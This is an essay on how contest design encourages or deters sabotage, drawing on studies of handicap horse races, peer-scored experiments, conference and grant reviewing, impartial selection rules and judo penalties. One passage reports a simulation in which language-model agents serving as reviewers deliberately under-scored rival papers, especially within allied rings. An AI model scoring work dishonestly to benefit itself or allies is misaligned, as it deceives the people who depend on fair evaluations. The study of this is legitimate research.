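Some organizers even out a contest by helping weaker contestants or hindering stronger ones. This encourages effort because nobody can take the result for granted, but it encourages sabotage for the same reason. Suppose one of two insiders is ahead by two standard deviations of luck, and the prize gap is $6,000. An hour of work or obstruction will seldom change the result, so it is worth only about $22 to either insider. If the organizer cancels the lead with a handicap, that hour is worth $60. This makes work more attractive, but it also makes obstruction worthwhile, since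 the first hour of obstruction costs the saboteur the equivalent of $40.

Horse racing offers a test, because many races use handicaps and officials investigate fouls. In a handicap race, better horses carry more weight. Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, studied 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012, of which about 60% were handicaps. The weights made races closer, with the favorite winning 41% of ordinary races but 27.5% of handicaps.

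Brown and Chowdhury measured sabotage by counting cases in which the stewards found a jockey guilty of interference, such as bumping another horse or forcing it off its line, excluding cases judged accidental. They found 1,099 cases, about one per 15 handicap races and one per 25 other races. Among individual riders, the rate was 0.68% in handicaps and 0.46% in other races. After controlling for the type of race, the distance, the prize money and the horse's chances, they found that the odds of interference were 57% higher in handicaps.

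The difference between handicaps and ordinary races remained when Brown and Chowdhury compared the same jockeys in both, which suggests it did not arise just because jockeys inclined to foul rode in more handicaps. Within each kind of race, interference was also more common when the betting odds showed an even field. Interference seems to have helped the guilty riders, who finished on average 1.43 places higher than the odds had predicted. The stewards usually suspended them instead of changing the result.

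The main doubt is that stewards may watch handicaps more closely because they expect trouble there. Horses also run nearer to one another in a close race, and accidental interference was slightly more common in handicaps, so some of the cases that stewards blamed on jockeys may have been caused by crowding.

The same data can be used to roughly check Konrad's argument, since a jockey usually gets in the way of one or two horses and not the whole field. In ordinary races, each additional runner lowered by about 5% the odds that a given jockey would interfere. In handicaps, the number of runners made no clear difference. Larger fields are also more crowded, which could hide some of their benefit. The races averaged nine runners, so most were already well beyond the small numbers at which Konrad expected sabotage to be common.

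Brown and Chowdhury make an exception for contests in which rivals cannot sabotage one another, such as college applications and innovation competitions. An organizer can safely make those contests as close as possible. In an office, a well-matched outside candidate can keep a strong employee working without giving that employee a new target for sabotage, whereas giving a weaker colleague a head start creates a rival the employee can sabotage.

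## What happens when contestants judge one another?

Entrants in an international design competition can't easily damage one another's work, but when the organizer asks them to score it, each can hurt rivals' chances by giving them low scores. Writing a 3 takes no longer than writing an 8, so sabotage takes almost no extra effort, and ∂c/∂s in the earlier condition is close to zero. The only remaining deterrents are a bad conscience and the fear of looking like a cheat.

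The organizer can seldom prove that a judge deliberately marked down a rival's good work, because honest judges disagree so much. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) cites a test that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran on its own reviewing in 2021. An independent second committee reached a different decision on 23% of papers, and about half of the accepted list changed.

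Most large firms use "360-degree feedback", in which colleagues as well as managers rate an employee, to help decide pay, bonuses and promotions, according to *Gender Differences in Performance Evaluations* (Görlitz and Sels, 2025).

### Envelopes, colleagues and a letter carrier

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, asked 160 students, in groups of eight, to spend 30 minutes preparing letters to job candidates for an economics department. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds because the student had to fill in a name and address, print the letter and address the envelope by hand. Afterwards, each student counted the envelopes in the other seven students' boxes and opened one from each box to rate its quality from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. For a neutral measure, the researchers hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to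 count and rate everything.

Each student's quality-adjusted output was the envelope count multiplied by the quality rating, and every student earned $1 per quality-adjusted envelope. In half of the sessions, the student with the highest total also won a $25 bonus. In some sessions, pay depended only on the supervisor's assessments, and in others it depended on the average of the supervisor's and the seven colleagues' assessments.

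When a student's score is the average of eight assessments, seven from rivals and one from the supervisor, a single report of zero can lower it noticeably. If a rival has ten perfect envelopes and one student reports zero, the rival's average drops by 10/8, or 1.25 envelopes. A student who reports zero for all seven rivals gains about that much on each of them, the equivalent of a minute and a half of extra work. Reporting zero for every rival is therefore the best choice for anyone who cares only about winning. If everyone did so, the supervisor's assessment alone would decide the ranking, and pay per envelope would fall from $1 to 12.5 cents.

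The table shows average output per student. Without a bonus, it made no significant difference whose assessments counted, so Carpenter and colleagues combined those sessions.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes completed | Quality-adjusted output, by the letter carrier | Quality-adjusted output, by colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor's assessment only | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
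| Bonus, everyone's assessments | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When only the supervisor assessed their work, the $25 bonus raised students' output by about 1.1 envelopes, or 8%, though the increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When colleagues' assessments also counted, students completed about 2.5 fewer envelopes than they did under the supervisor alone, and fewer than students who had no bonus to compete for.

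The bonus was expensive even with a neutral judge. It added about 9.4 quality-adjusted envelopes per group and cost $25 plus the extra piece rates, so it would pay for itself only if each envelope were worth more than about $3.67 to the organizer.

### Work that nobody did

No student destroyed an envelope. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the missing output to what students expected of one another. In a survey at the end, they asked whether each student had expected peers to report their output correctly. In the sessions where peers' assessments could decide the bonus, only 60% said yes, compared with nearly everyone in the other sessions. Students who expected fair reports produced about 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes than those who did not. When the researchers controlled for this expectation, peer scoring had no further effect on output.

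This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. It comes mostly from about 16 students in the peer-scored contest who expected unfair reports. They also answered the survey after the scoring, when a student who had worked slowly, or had just marked down seven colleagues, had a reason to call the others unfair.

Their suspicion was justified, though. Almost 80% of students' counts matched the letter carrier's when no bonus was at stake, but fewer than half did when the counts could decide the bonus. Students credited a colleague with fewer than five envelopes in 22 of roughly 280 reports, and with none in nine, so most stopped well short of the most selfish strategy.

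Contestants were harder on colleagues who had done more. In the peer-scored contest, students left out about one envelope for every four by which a colleague was ahead of them, and did not systematically miscount for colleagues who were not ahead. They underrated quality even when a colleague had only matched their output, scoring the work about 0.19 below the letter carrier's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap grew with the colleague's lead. This supports the prediction that the strongest contestant is sabotaged most, and unlike football or judo, the contest gave each student seven possible targets. But students could lie about one rival and still lie as easily about another, so they did not have to choose between targets.

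Students under-rated their colleagues even when they knew that their scores would not affect anyone's pay. When the supervisor alone decided the bonus, they credited colleagues with about one envelope fewer than the letter carrier did, compared with two fewer when their scores counted. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competition creates some hostility even when acting on it brings no gain, and that this hostility accounts for 47% of the under-rating in the peer-scored contest. The exact share is uncertain because the one-envelope shortfall could be due to chance.

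These figures come from the working paper. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) published the study under the same title and again concluded that tournaments increase effort only without office politics, and that workers produce less because they expect sabotage.

### Scoring matters of taste

Counting envelopes leaves less room for honest disagreement than most peer evaluation does. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) studied a task where quality is largely a matter of taste. Their 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice, much as scientists submit papers to journals. In every round, they scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their artists money.

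In one version of the exhibition, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the other, the successful artists split the reward. If three artists split $12, for example, each receives $4, but one who keeps a rival out receives $6. Under the fixed reward, keeping a rival out earns an artist nothing extra.

In The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti reports that when artists shared the reward, some reviewers deliberately gave lower scores to pictures competing for the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers also agreed with one another less, and the pictures became more varied and innovative.

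Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people outside the experiment to check whether reviewers had chosen the best pictures. By those ratings, competition did not significantly raise creativity. It led reviewers to reject more pictures, but the displayed ones were no better on average, because good pictures were among those rejected. Because the experiment changed the incentives of artists and reviewers together, it cannot show whether the added variety would persist if artists competed but somebody else judged.

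### How far do people go?

In a contest in Gothenburg, Görlitz and Sels put 140 students into groups of five and gave them three minutes to list unusual uses for a sheet of paper. Each student then scored every list in the group, including their own, from 0 to 10. The student with the highest total received 500 Swedish kronor, about $50, and the others received 50 kronor each.

Students had the best chance of winning if they gave themselves 10 and everyone else 0, but only eight of the 140 did so. In the groups that had no other information, men gave themselves 8.0 on average and their rivals 3.4, while women gave themselves 6.7 and their rivals 4.5. Men's and women's lists did not differ significantly on an objective creativity score based on the number, rarity and variety of the answers. The gap between men's and women's scores was statistically significant only for the scores they gave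 themselves, so the study is better evidence of boasting than of sabotage.

This partial restraint did not make the results accurate. Among contestants whose lists had the best objective score in their group, 29% of the women and 43% of the men won. A random draw would have picked them 20% of the time.

Before the scoring, Görlitz and Sels told the other half of the groups that everyone would see the objective scores at the end, although these would not affect the prize. The average margin between men's scores for themselves and for their rivals then fell from 4.6 points to 2.4, about the same as women's. The deserving contestant also won more often, in 42% of cases for women and 50% for men, but each version had only 14 contests, so the increase could easily be luck.

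In the theory presented in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024), contestants weigh the pleasure of winning against the discomfort of being identified as cheats. Lying should then be more common where quality is hard to measure, because an unfair score can pass for an honest opinion. The Gothenburg results fit this prediction, but an organizer who had an objective score for every entry could use it to award the prize. Publishing neutral scores is more useful where outsiders can check only a few entries. The experiment did not test that situation.

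Concern for reputation doesn't necessarily make people accurate. ESMT Berlin's *Individuals less likely to evaluate peers negatively if facing evaluation themselves* (2024) describes research on Wikipedia members, who considered how others would see them when choosing whom to evaluate and how. Evaluators who are about to be evaluated themselves may be too lenient, and lenient evaluations give an organizer little help in identifying the best contestant.

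### Reviewers who compete with authors

Machine-learning conferences have recently drawn more of their reviewers from the authors competing for acceptance. The largest conferences now receive tens of thousands of papers per cycle, partly because AI tools have made papers easier to write. Under the rules Li and colleagues describe for the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an author may submit at most 20 papers, anyone who submits three or more must review at least six, and only people with accepted papers at major venues count as qualified reviewers. A low score can therefore keep a competitor from getting into the conference and from later qualifying as a reviewer.

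At a large conference, one dishonest review should benefit its writer little. Suppose a reviewer pushes a good paper out, and any of 200 rejected papers might take its place. A reviewer with two papers among the 200 gains a 1% chance of one more acceptance, and the other authors get the rest of the benefit. This is Konrad's "small number" argument again. The gain is larger if the reviewer belongs to a ring of allies. If five allies have two papers each among the 200, one act of sabotage gives the ring a 5% chance of one more acceptance, at the same risk to the reviewer.

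Li and colleagues simulated peer review among competing researchers, matching their simulations to public statistics from NeurIPS and ICLR. In the basic version, 500 researchers in five fields both wrote and reviewed papers. Each paper had four reviewers, and the top 27% of papers in each field were accepted. A saboteur scored a paper two steps below its honest score on a six-step scale and faced a 1% chance of being audited and temporarily banned.

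Self-interested reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time when everybody could submit the same number of papers, and 61% of the time when researchers with higher past scores could submit more. The total value of the accepted papers fell by 1.5% in the first case and 13.5% in the second. Tying privileges to scores restored much of the motive for sabotage that reviewers lose when they have many competitors.

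Restricting who may review also gave an advantage to researchers who started out as qualified reviewers. With honest reviewing, they had almost the same number of papers accepted per round as the rest (0.285 and 0.282). The gap widened when sabotage was possible, to 0.316 against 0.287.

Li and colleagues also ran smaller conferences of 50 agents controlled by language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in some and Qwen3.7-Flash in others. Reviewers outside any ring took 10% to 20% of their chances to sabotage, while ring members took 75% to 80% with DeepSeek and 30% to 32% with Qwen. Part of the gap between ring members and other reviewers remained when the researchers told ring members to count only their own papers, so the shared goal does not fully explain it.

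Sabotage did not always make these smaller conferences worse. With DeepSeek agents and equal submission limits, the total value of accepted papers was 8% higher when sabotage was possible than when reviewing was honest. This was probably because fewer agents chose to submit nothing, so the conference had more papers to accept.

These figures don't measure how often human reviewers mark down their competitors. An organizer might be able to find out from the pattern of scores, even though no single score would prove manipulation. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) designed a statistical test for contestants who rank their peers strategically, and proved that it seldom raises false alarms. The test detected much of the manipulation in data from an experiment where people had a reason to manipulate.

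### The case against outside judges

The envelope bonus raised output only when the supervisor alone decided it, which supports appointing judges who do not compete. But such judges may not know enough to evaluate work that is harder to measure than a count of envelopes. In a research team, perhaps only the colleagues know who had the idea that made the project work. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that academia, the arts and companies use peer evaluation because it draws on this expert knowledge.

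A poorly informed judge also makes the result depend more on luck. In Lazear and Rosen's model, if the judge's errors double the standard deviation of luck, the organizer must double the gap between prizes to get the same effort. Contestants would then gain as much as before from damaging a rival's work, and they would face twice the risk.

Outside judges can also be hard to find. A conference with 20,000 submissions and four reviews for each needs 80,000 reviews. At 4.3 reviews per person, the average in simulations by Li and colleagues, that would take about 18,600 qualified reviewers with no paper of their own at stake. Some conferences have instead required every eligible author to be available to review, as EMNLP, a language processing conference, did in 2025.

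*Position* (2026), which proposes a system of credits for reviewers, calls this obligation a "slow-acting poison", mainly because it makes people review work they do not understand. It also acknowledges that submissions would overwhelm the system if everyone could opt out freely. It would therefore let unsuitable reviewers decline but still hold authors responsible for a share of the reviewing. Reviewers would then have more relevant expertise, but many would still be competitors.

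A third objection is that contestants can try to sway an outside judge. In 1988 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used the term *influence activities* for the effort people put into shaping a decision maker's beliefs. Examples include flattering the manager, polishing a presentation more than it needs and passing on a rumor about a colleague. A wider prize gap encourages this lobbying as well as obstruction. Praising one's own work takes time away from the job, as does running down a colleague's, though only the latter is sabotage.

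The organizer can limit lobbying by restricting access to the judge or deciding by fixed criteria such as seniority. Both measures keep true information from the judge along with the flattery. The organizer can also weaken the incentives, as in the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues. Carpenter and colleagues, citing Chan's work, note another option, which is to hire from outside instead of promoting internally.

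Judges who aren't competing may still favor friends who are. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, favoritism changed who got in far more than sabotage did. For every 1% of reviews that inflated an ally's score, 4.4% of the accepted list changed, compared with 0.7% for every 1% that marked down a rival. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, since simulated allies always gave the top score while saboteurs lowered scores by only two steps. Even so, an organizer who replaces rivals with the contestants' former colleagues may not get a better list.

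### What a separate judge leaves in place

Separating the roles of contestant and judge takes scoring away from people who could gain by misusing it. If contestants trust the new judge, it also removes the fear of unfair scores that seems to have discouraged the envelope stuffers. It does not stop a contestant from hiding a finding or damaging a rival's work, because an impartial judge will still score the damaged work lower.

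Contestants' opinions can also reach a manager informally, because a manager who cannot see everyone's work will ask around. In the envelope experiment, students marked colleagues down even when the scores they gave did not count, so informal advice from competitors may be biased too. It should still be more useful than scores that decide the prize. When scores did not count, the total shortfall was only about half as large as when they decided the prize, and colleagues with a bigger lead did not receive noticeably harsher quality ratings, so a manager could more easily tell which of several strong colleagues was best.

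Some organizers may do well to let the contestants decide. FernUni's *peer evaluations in bonus pool arrangements* describes an experiment in which team members proposed how to divide a bonus. Under some conditions, letting the team divide the bonus could improve both effort and the quality of the evaluations. Where too few outsiders understand the work, the organizer can also keep contestants as judges but use an impartial rule, under which their scores cannot affect their own chances of winning.

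## Can contestants judge one another without gaining from it?

According to Holzman and Moulin's *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (2013), a rule is impartial exactly when no contestant can affect whether they win by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. If the organizer uses a lottery, changing that report must not affect the contestant's probability of winning.

Ranking contestants by their plain average peer score lets them gain from how they judge one another. They don't score themselves, but they can improve their rank by giving rivals low scores. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla score one another from 0 to 10. Ana gets 8 from Ben and 7 from Carla, for an average of 7.5. Ben averages 7 and Carla 5, so Ana wins. But if Ben gives Ana a 5 instead of an 8, her average drops to 6 and Ben wins.

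### Two groups that score each other

The simplest remedy is to stop contestants from scoring anyone they are competing with. With six contestants and two equal prizes, this takes four steps:

1. The organizer draws lots to split the contestants into two groups of three.
2. Each contestant scores the three people in the other group.
3. The organizer averages the three scores that each contestant received.
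4. The contestant with the highest average in each group wins a prize.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are in one group and Dev, Eva and Finn are in another. Each group scores only the other, and contestants compete only against members of their own group. If Ana gives Dev, Eva and Finn zeros, she may change which of them wins, but she cannot change her own result. The same is true of the other five. If the organizer merged the groups into a single ranking, Ana could move up by marking down everyone in the other group.

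This partition rule can miss one of the two best contestants. The best contestant shares a group with two of the other five, so the second best is in that group 40% of the time. Even if everybody scores honestly and accurately, the other group's prize then goes to the third best (30% of the time overall) or the fourth best (10%). The loss per prize is smaller when there are more prizes. If a large field splits in half and each half gets five of ten prizes, on average 1.2 of the ten best contestants miss out. With 100 prizes, about four of the best 100 miss out.

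The rule also leaves useful knowledge unused, since Ana never scores Ben, whose work she may know best. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which six contestants nominate one another for two places. The best pair has five nominations in total, but the rule does not count nominations within each group, so it picks a pair with four.

### Letting the number of winners vary

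The partition rule misses strong contestants when too many of them land in the same group. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) presents a rule that gives such a group more winners. Each contestant divides one point among the people they review, all of whom are in other groups. A group's share of the prizes equals its share of all the points. Ana can't enlarge her own group's share by giving low scores, because her whole point must go to other groups. If she gives everyone zero, the organizer divides her point equally among the people she reviewed.

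Suppose 30 contestants in five groups of six compete for ten prizes. The partition rule would take two winners from each group. Suppose also that the 24 people outside one strong group give it 40% of their points, instead of the 25% it would get from an even spread. The group receives 9.6 of the 30 points, which entitles it to 3.2 prizes. A lottery settles the fraction, so the group gets three winners 80% of the time and four winners 20% of the time.

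This hardly helps in a contest of six. With two groups, everyone must give their whole point to the other group, so each group always gets half the prizes. With three groups of two, even a pair that received every point from the other four contestants would be entitled to only 1.33 of the two prizes, so both would win a third of the time. In larger simulated contests, Aziz and colleagues found that their rule selected good contestants more often and more consistently than earlier impartial rules.

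One of those earlier rules, Credible Subset, does not use groups. It draws winners from the contestants with the highest scores, plus anyone who could have joined them by giving nobody any points. All of them have the same chance of winning, so none gains by withholding points. To keep that chance constant, the organizer must sometimes award no prizes. With ten prizes and five reviews per contestant, this can happen up to a third of the time, which few organizers would accept.

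### What no impartial rule can guarantee

Without a lottery, an impartial rule can pick a winner who has less support than a losing contestant. Suppose Ana and Ben nominate each other for a single prize, and the rule picks Ana. If Ben withdraws his nomination, impartiality requires that he still lose. Ana then wins with no nominations, although Ben has one.

Alon and colleagues proved that this problem arises in contests of any size, and for any fixed number of winners short of everyone. Without a lottery, no impartial rule can guarantee that at least one winner was nominated whenever anyone was. They illustrate this with the television show *Survivor*, where contestants vote to eliminate one another. If contestants instead voted for people they trusted, an impartial rule could still eliminate the only person who received a vote.

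This proof lets contestants nominate nobody, as Ben did. Holzman and Moulin required everyone to nominate exactly one other person for a single prize, and still found that no impartial rule without a lottery can guarantee both of these things:

- the winner has at least one nomination;
- a contestant whom everyone else nominates wins.

An organizer can guarantee either that a unanimous favorite wins or that the winner has at least one nomination. Under one rule, the organizer names a default winner in advance and ignores that person's vote. Anybody else needs an absolute majority to win. A unanimous favorite always wins, but if nobody else gets a majority, the prize goes to the default winner, even if nobody nominated them. Under another rule, one contestant's nomination chooses the default winner. The winner then always has a nomination, but the contestant who makes that choice can never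 win, however good they are.

Holzman and Moulin's best compromise, which requires at least seven contestants, divides them into districts, such as scientific fields. A contestant who gets an absolute majority in their own district becomes a local winner. Everyone else's original nominations then determine which local winner wins overall. Unlike the two-group rule, this method uses what people know about colleagues in their own field. It still needs a default winner in case no district produces a majority.

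Lotteries give better guarantees. Alon and colleagues showed that splitting contestants at random into two groups selects winners who have, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the best possible set of winners. Half of the nominations, on average, fall within a group and don't count, and fixing the number of places per group can lose up to half of the rest. With more winners and more groups, the guarantee approaches 100%. In *Optimal Impartial Selection*, Fischer and Klimm found a rule for a single prize that guarantees half of the highest number of nominations, and proved that no impartial rule can guarantee more. These figures describe the worst case, such as a contest with only one nomination, so an organizer with many scores per entry can expect to do better.

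It also helps if the organizer can award an extra prize, which a firm with one job to fill can't do. Olckers and Walsh call this flexibility crucial in their survey of impartial rules. Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, propose a rule that shows why. Suppose Ana has five nominations and Ben, who nominated her, has four. Ben could have forced a tie by nominating someone else, so the rule gives him a prize as well, and he loses nothing by nominating honestly.

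### Dividing a bonus

Money is easier to award impartially than a job, because everybody can have some of it. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) proposes rules under which people report only how much their colleagues deserve relative to one another, and nobody's report affects their own share. If there is a division that fits all the reports, everyone gets their share of it. With four or more people, these rules always pay out the whole sum, which is impossible with three.

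Suppose three colleagues have $700 to divide. Ana thinks Ben deserves twice as much as Carla, Ben thinks Carla deserves twice as much as Ana, and Carla thinks Ana deserves twice as much as Ben. The only rule for three people that meets the requirements gives Ana a fraction of the money equal to

1 / (1 + Carla's due relative to Ana's, according to Ben + Ben's due relative to Ana's, according to Carla)

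Ana's share is 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or two-sevenths, of the $700, which is $200. Ben and Carla also get $200 each, and $100 is left over. The organizer can't give the $100 to Ana, because her report affected how much Ben and Carla received and therefore how much was left.

With four or more people, the organizer can split the sum into one equal part per person and ignore a different person's opinion when dividing each part. That person receives whatever is left after the others take their shares. With three people, ignoring one person's opinion would leave nobody to compare the other two.

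### Spite, friends and careless scores

Impartiality removes one motive for unfair scoring, the desire to win the current prize. Spite remains, and the students in the envelope experiment marked colleagues down even when they gained nothing by it. A contestant may also want to weaken somebody they expect to compete with next year. And contestants can still improve their chances of winning by damaging a rival's actual work, as they can with a separate judge.

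Deals between friends are harder to prevent. Two contestants in different groups can both gain by promising each other top marks. Alon and colleagues proved that any rule that stops even pairs from doing this is little better than a lottery. With 100 contestants and ten places, choosing winners at random guarantees, on average, 10% of the nominations held by the ten most-nominated contestants. No rule that prevents deals between pairs can guarantee more than about 10.1%.

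Impartial rules also give contestants no reason to score carefully. Holzman and Moulin note that every possible report is equally good for the contestant who submits it, so contestants gain nothing by spending a week reading instead of scoring at random.

Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, tried to reward careful scoring. Merrifield, an astronomer, had received 113 applications for telescope time to assess within three weeks. He and Saari proposed that applicants should instead rank a few of one another's proposals in the order they thought other astronomers would choose. The organizer would combine these lists, then move applicants a few places up if their own list matched the combined ranking well, and down if it matched badly. The match for a reviewer with m proposals is

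Q = 1 − (sum of the differences between the two sets of ranks) / (m²/2, rounded down)

Q is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an exactly reversed list. Merrifield and Saari simulated a contest of 100 applicants in which 85% of reviewers were competent, 10% ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed their lists. Q separated the three kinds of reviewer fairly well, and removing the worst reviewers improved the final ranking.

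A subtler saboteur would be harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer with eight proposals puts the best one last but ranks the other seven in the right order. The differences in rank add up to 14, so Q is 1 − 14/32, or 0.56. Merrifield and Saari suggested a bonus above about 0.6 and a penalty below about 0.3, so this reviewer would get neither.

The bonus also breaks impartiality, because applicants' reports affect their own place. Aziz and colleagues make this criticism of a US National Science Foundation pilot that gave similar bonus points. Reviewers in the pilot gained by guessing what others would think, even if they disagreed with it. Aziz and colleagues add that removing the bonus might be worse, since reviewers could then gain by marking down rivals.

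An auditor can avoid penalizing honest disagreement by checking who benefits from low scores. If, over many reviews, reviewers who compete with an entry consistently score it lower than reviewers who don't, they are probably scoring strategically. Under the partition rule, this pattern should not appear, so the auditor can concentrate on carelessness and favors.

### Telescope time

Astronomers were the first to try applicant review on a large scale. The Gemini Observatory introduced it for a fast-track program that receives at most 10% of the observatory's observing time, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). Applicants agreed to review up to about ten other proposals, and Gemini removed the proposal of anyone who missed the deadline. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes an earlier trial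 with Canadian-led proposals, in which the applicants' ranking agreed to some extent with the regular committee's grades. The applicants the committee rated highest did not take part, so the trial couldn't show whether rivals would recognize the best work.

ALMA, a large array of radio telescopes in Chile, tested applicant review on 249 proposals, as *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) describes. It then used applicant review to allocate most of its observing time in 2021. By 2022, applicants reviewed all proposals except those for the largest programs. ALMA receives about 1,700 proposals a year, according to *Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy* (2024).

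In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared the new system, in which applicants review proposals, with the old panels, using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. They concluded that applicants produced a similar overall ranking structure. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) gives their figures for how much reviewers' ranks of the same proposal varied. The median spread was 2.63 for applicants, 2.59 for panel members before they met, and 2.40 after they discussed the proposals.

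Applicants therefore disagreed barely more than panel members working alone, which is mildly reassuring about sabotage. But ALMA also began hiding applicants' names when it adopted the system, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. All three figures are also high. Ranking ten proposals at random would produce a spread between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the formula, so a good deal of strategic scoring could look like ordinary disagreement.

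### Research grants

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, began trying applicant review in 2024. *Applicants as reviewers* evaluates a trial at the foundation in which 323 applicants each reviewed four or five of 140 proposals, while a panel of eight judged the same proposals separately. The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven. They had three in common, compared with about 0.8 expected by chance.

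The applicants' choices also depended heavily on who reviewed what. When the evaluators redrew the reviews at random 500 times, an average of only 5.5 of the ten chosen proposals were chosen again. The partition rule, applied by splitting the 140 proposals into two pools with five grants each, would displace only about 1.2 of the ten best, compared with the average of 4.5 displaced by redrawing the reviews.

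In this trial the foundation used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging. This limits the damage from a reviewer who gives a zero, but it isn't impartial, because a moderately low score may survive the trimming and still hurt a rival.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, uses the partition rule. For a 2025 fellowship program, UKRI split applicants into two groups that reviewed each other's applications, with each applicant reviewing about eight (*Distributed Peer Review*, 2025). It also avoided assignments in which two or three applicants would review one another, which makes it harder for friends to trade favors. UKRI later used two groups for a computing-time program, and its arts and humanities council, AHRC (2026), adopted applicant review for the outline stage of large grants.

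The fellowship guidance promises that the scores applicants give won't affect their own position, which is true only if UKRI ranks the groups separately. *Distributed Peer Review* (2026), UKRI's rules for a recent environmental research program, explicitly states that UKRI ranks each application only within its own pool. Applicants had from November 9 to December 4, 2026 to review up to six applications from the other pool. Moderators can discard suspect reviews, and UKRI may reject the application of a reviewer who keeps giving low scores without justification. This departs slightly from strict impartiality, because a reviewer can now lose the grant over a bad review, but it is sensible because it gives applicants a reason to be careful and no way to gain by marking others down.

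UKRI's first trial of applicant review took 53% to 65% less time than its typical programs, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. Reviewers' agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per application to 0.7 with nine. Applicant review makes nine reviewers feasible because every applicant also reviews. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that 83% of funded applicants and 60% of unfunded ones at the Volkswagen Foundation were positive about taking part in such a program again. These results show that applicant review is practical and fairly popular, but they are weak evidence on sabotage. A funder could learn more by having half of its applicants score their direct competitors and the other half score a separate pool, then comparing the scores.

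The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* provisionally concludes that the method will not completely replace panels. In *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction*, Stafford and Butters, two of the trial's evaluators, doubt that the method suits programs whose proposals cover very different topics. Applicants to such a program may know no more about one another's work than an outsider would, and the organizer then has little reason to ask rivals to judge.

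## Do penalties and retaliation deter sabotage?

An impartial rule stops contestants from gaining by the scores they give, but they can still gain by damaging a rival's work. The organizer can respond by making that damage more expensive for whoever does it, which raises ∂c/∂s in the condition for sabotage. What a penalty adds to the cost of an act is

size of the penalty × chance of detection

In the earlier example with a $6,000 prize gap, an hour of obstruction was worth $60 and the first hour cost $40, so an expected penalty of just over $20 an hour would stop it. If each hour carries a 2% risk of detection, a fine slightly above $1,000 is enough. If the risk is 0.2%, the fine has to exceed $10,000, the winner's entire prize.

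Contestants also have an incentive to choose forms of sabotage that are hard to detect. An engineer who deletes a colleague's files leaves a trace, but one who withholds a useful finding just looks too busy to share it. A penalty for deleting files may therefore lead engineers to withhold more findings. The organizer could punish on weaker evidence, but would then punish some people who only forgot to mention what they found.

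### A free foul in judo

Sport largely avoids the detection problem, because referees watch every move. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) uses a change in the rules of judo to study what happens when the punishment for sabotage becomes lighter. Judo referees give a penalty, called a *shido*, for minor offenses such as bending back an opponent's finger, leaving the contest area or defending excessively. Until the end of 2008, a fighter's first penalty gave the opponent the lowest possible score. From January 2009, it brought only a warning. The consequences of the second and third penalties stayed the same, and a fourth still lost the fight.

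Balafoutas and colleagues compared all 1,422 fights at the last world championships under the old rule and the first under the new one.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with one penalty | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to a fighter's first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
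| Fights decided by penalties | 10.6% | 17.3% |

Penalties had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the increase did not continue an existing trend. Strong and weak fighters responded about equally. The contests also became less attractive to watch. Scores from legitimate attacks fell from 1.31 to 1.21 per fight, and spectators at a later tournament strongly disagreed that they wanted to see as many penalties as possible.

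Puzzlingly, the share of fighters with two or more penalties tripled, although those penalties carried the same consequences as before. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that a fighter who can commit one foul without consequence does so at the first sign of trouble, and then commits others as the fight goes on.

Changes in refereeing could also explain the rise in penalties. *New IJF Refereeing Rules 2008* (Kawaguchi, 2008), a notice from a member of the sport's refereeing commission, shows that the free warning was introduced alongside other changes. The new rules also penalized most direct grabs at an opponent's trousers and called for strict application of the rules on defensive posture, false attacks and refusing to take a grip. Referees may also give a free warning more readily than a penalty that affects the score. Any of these changes would have produced more penalties even if the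 fighters had behaved exactly as before, and stricter refereeing explains the extra second and third penalties more simply than a free first foul does. Removing the penalty for a first foul probably did lead to more sabotage, but the doubling of penalties likely overstates the effect.

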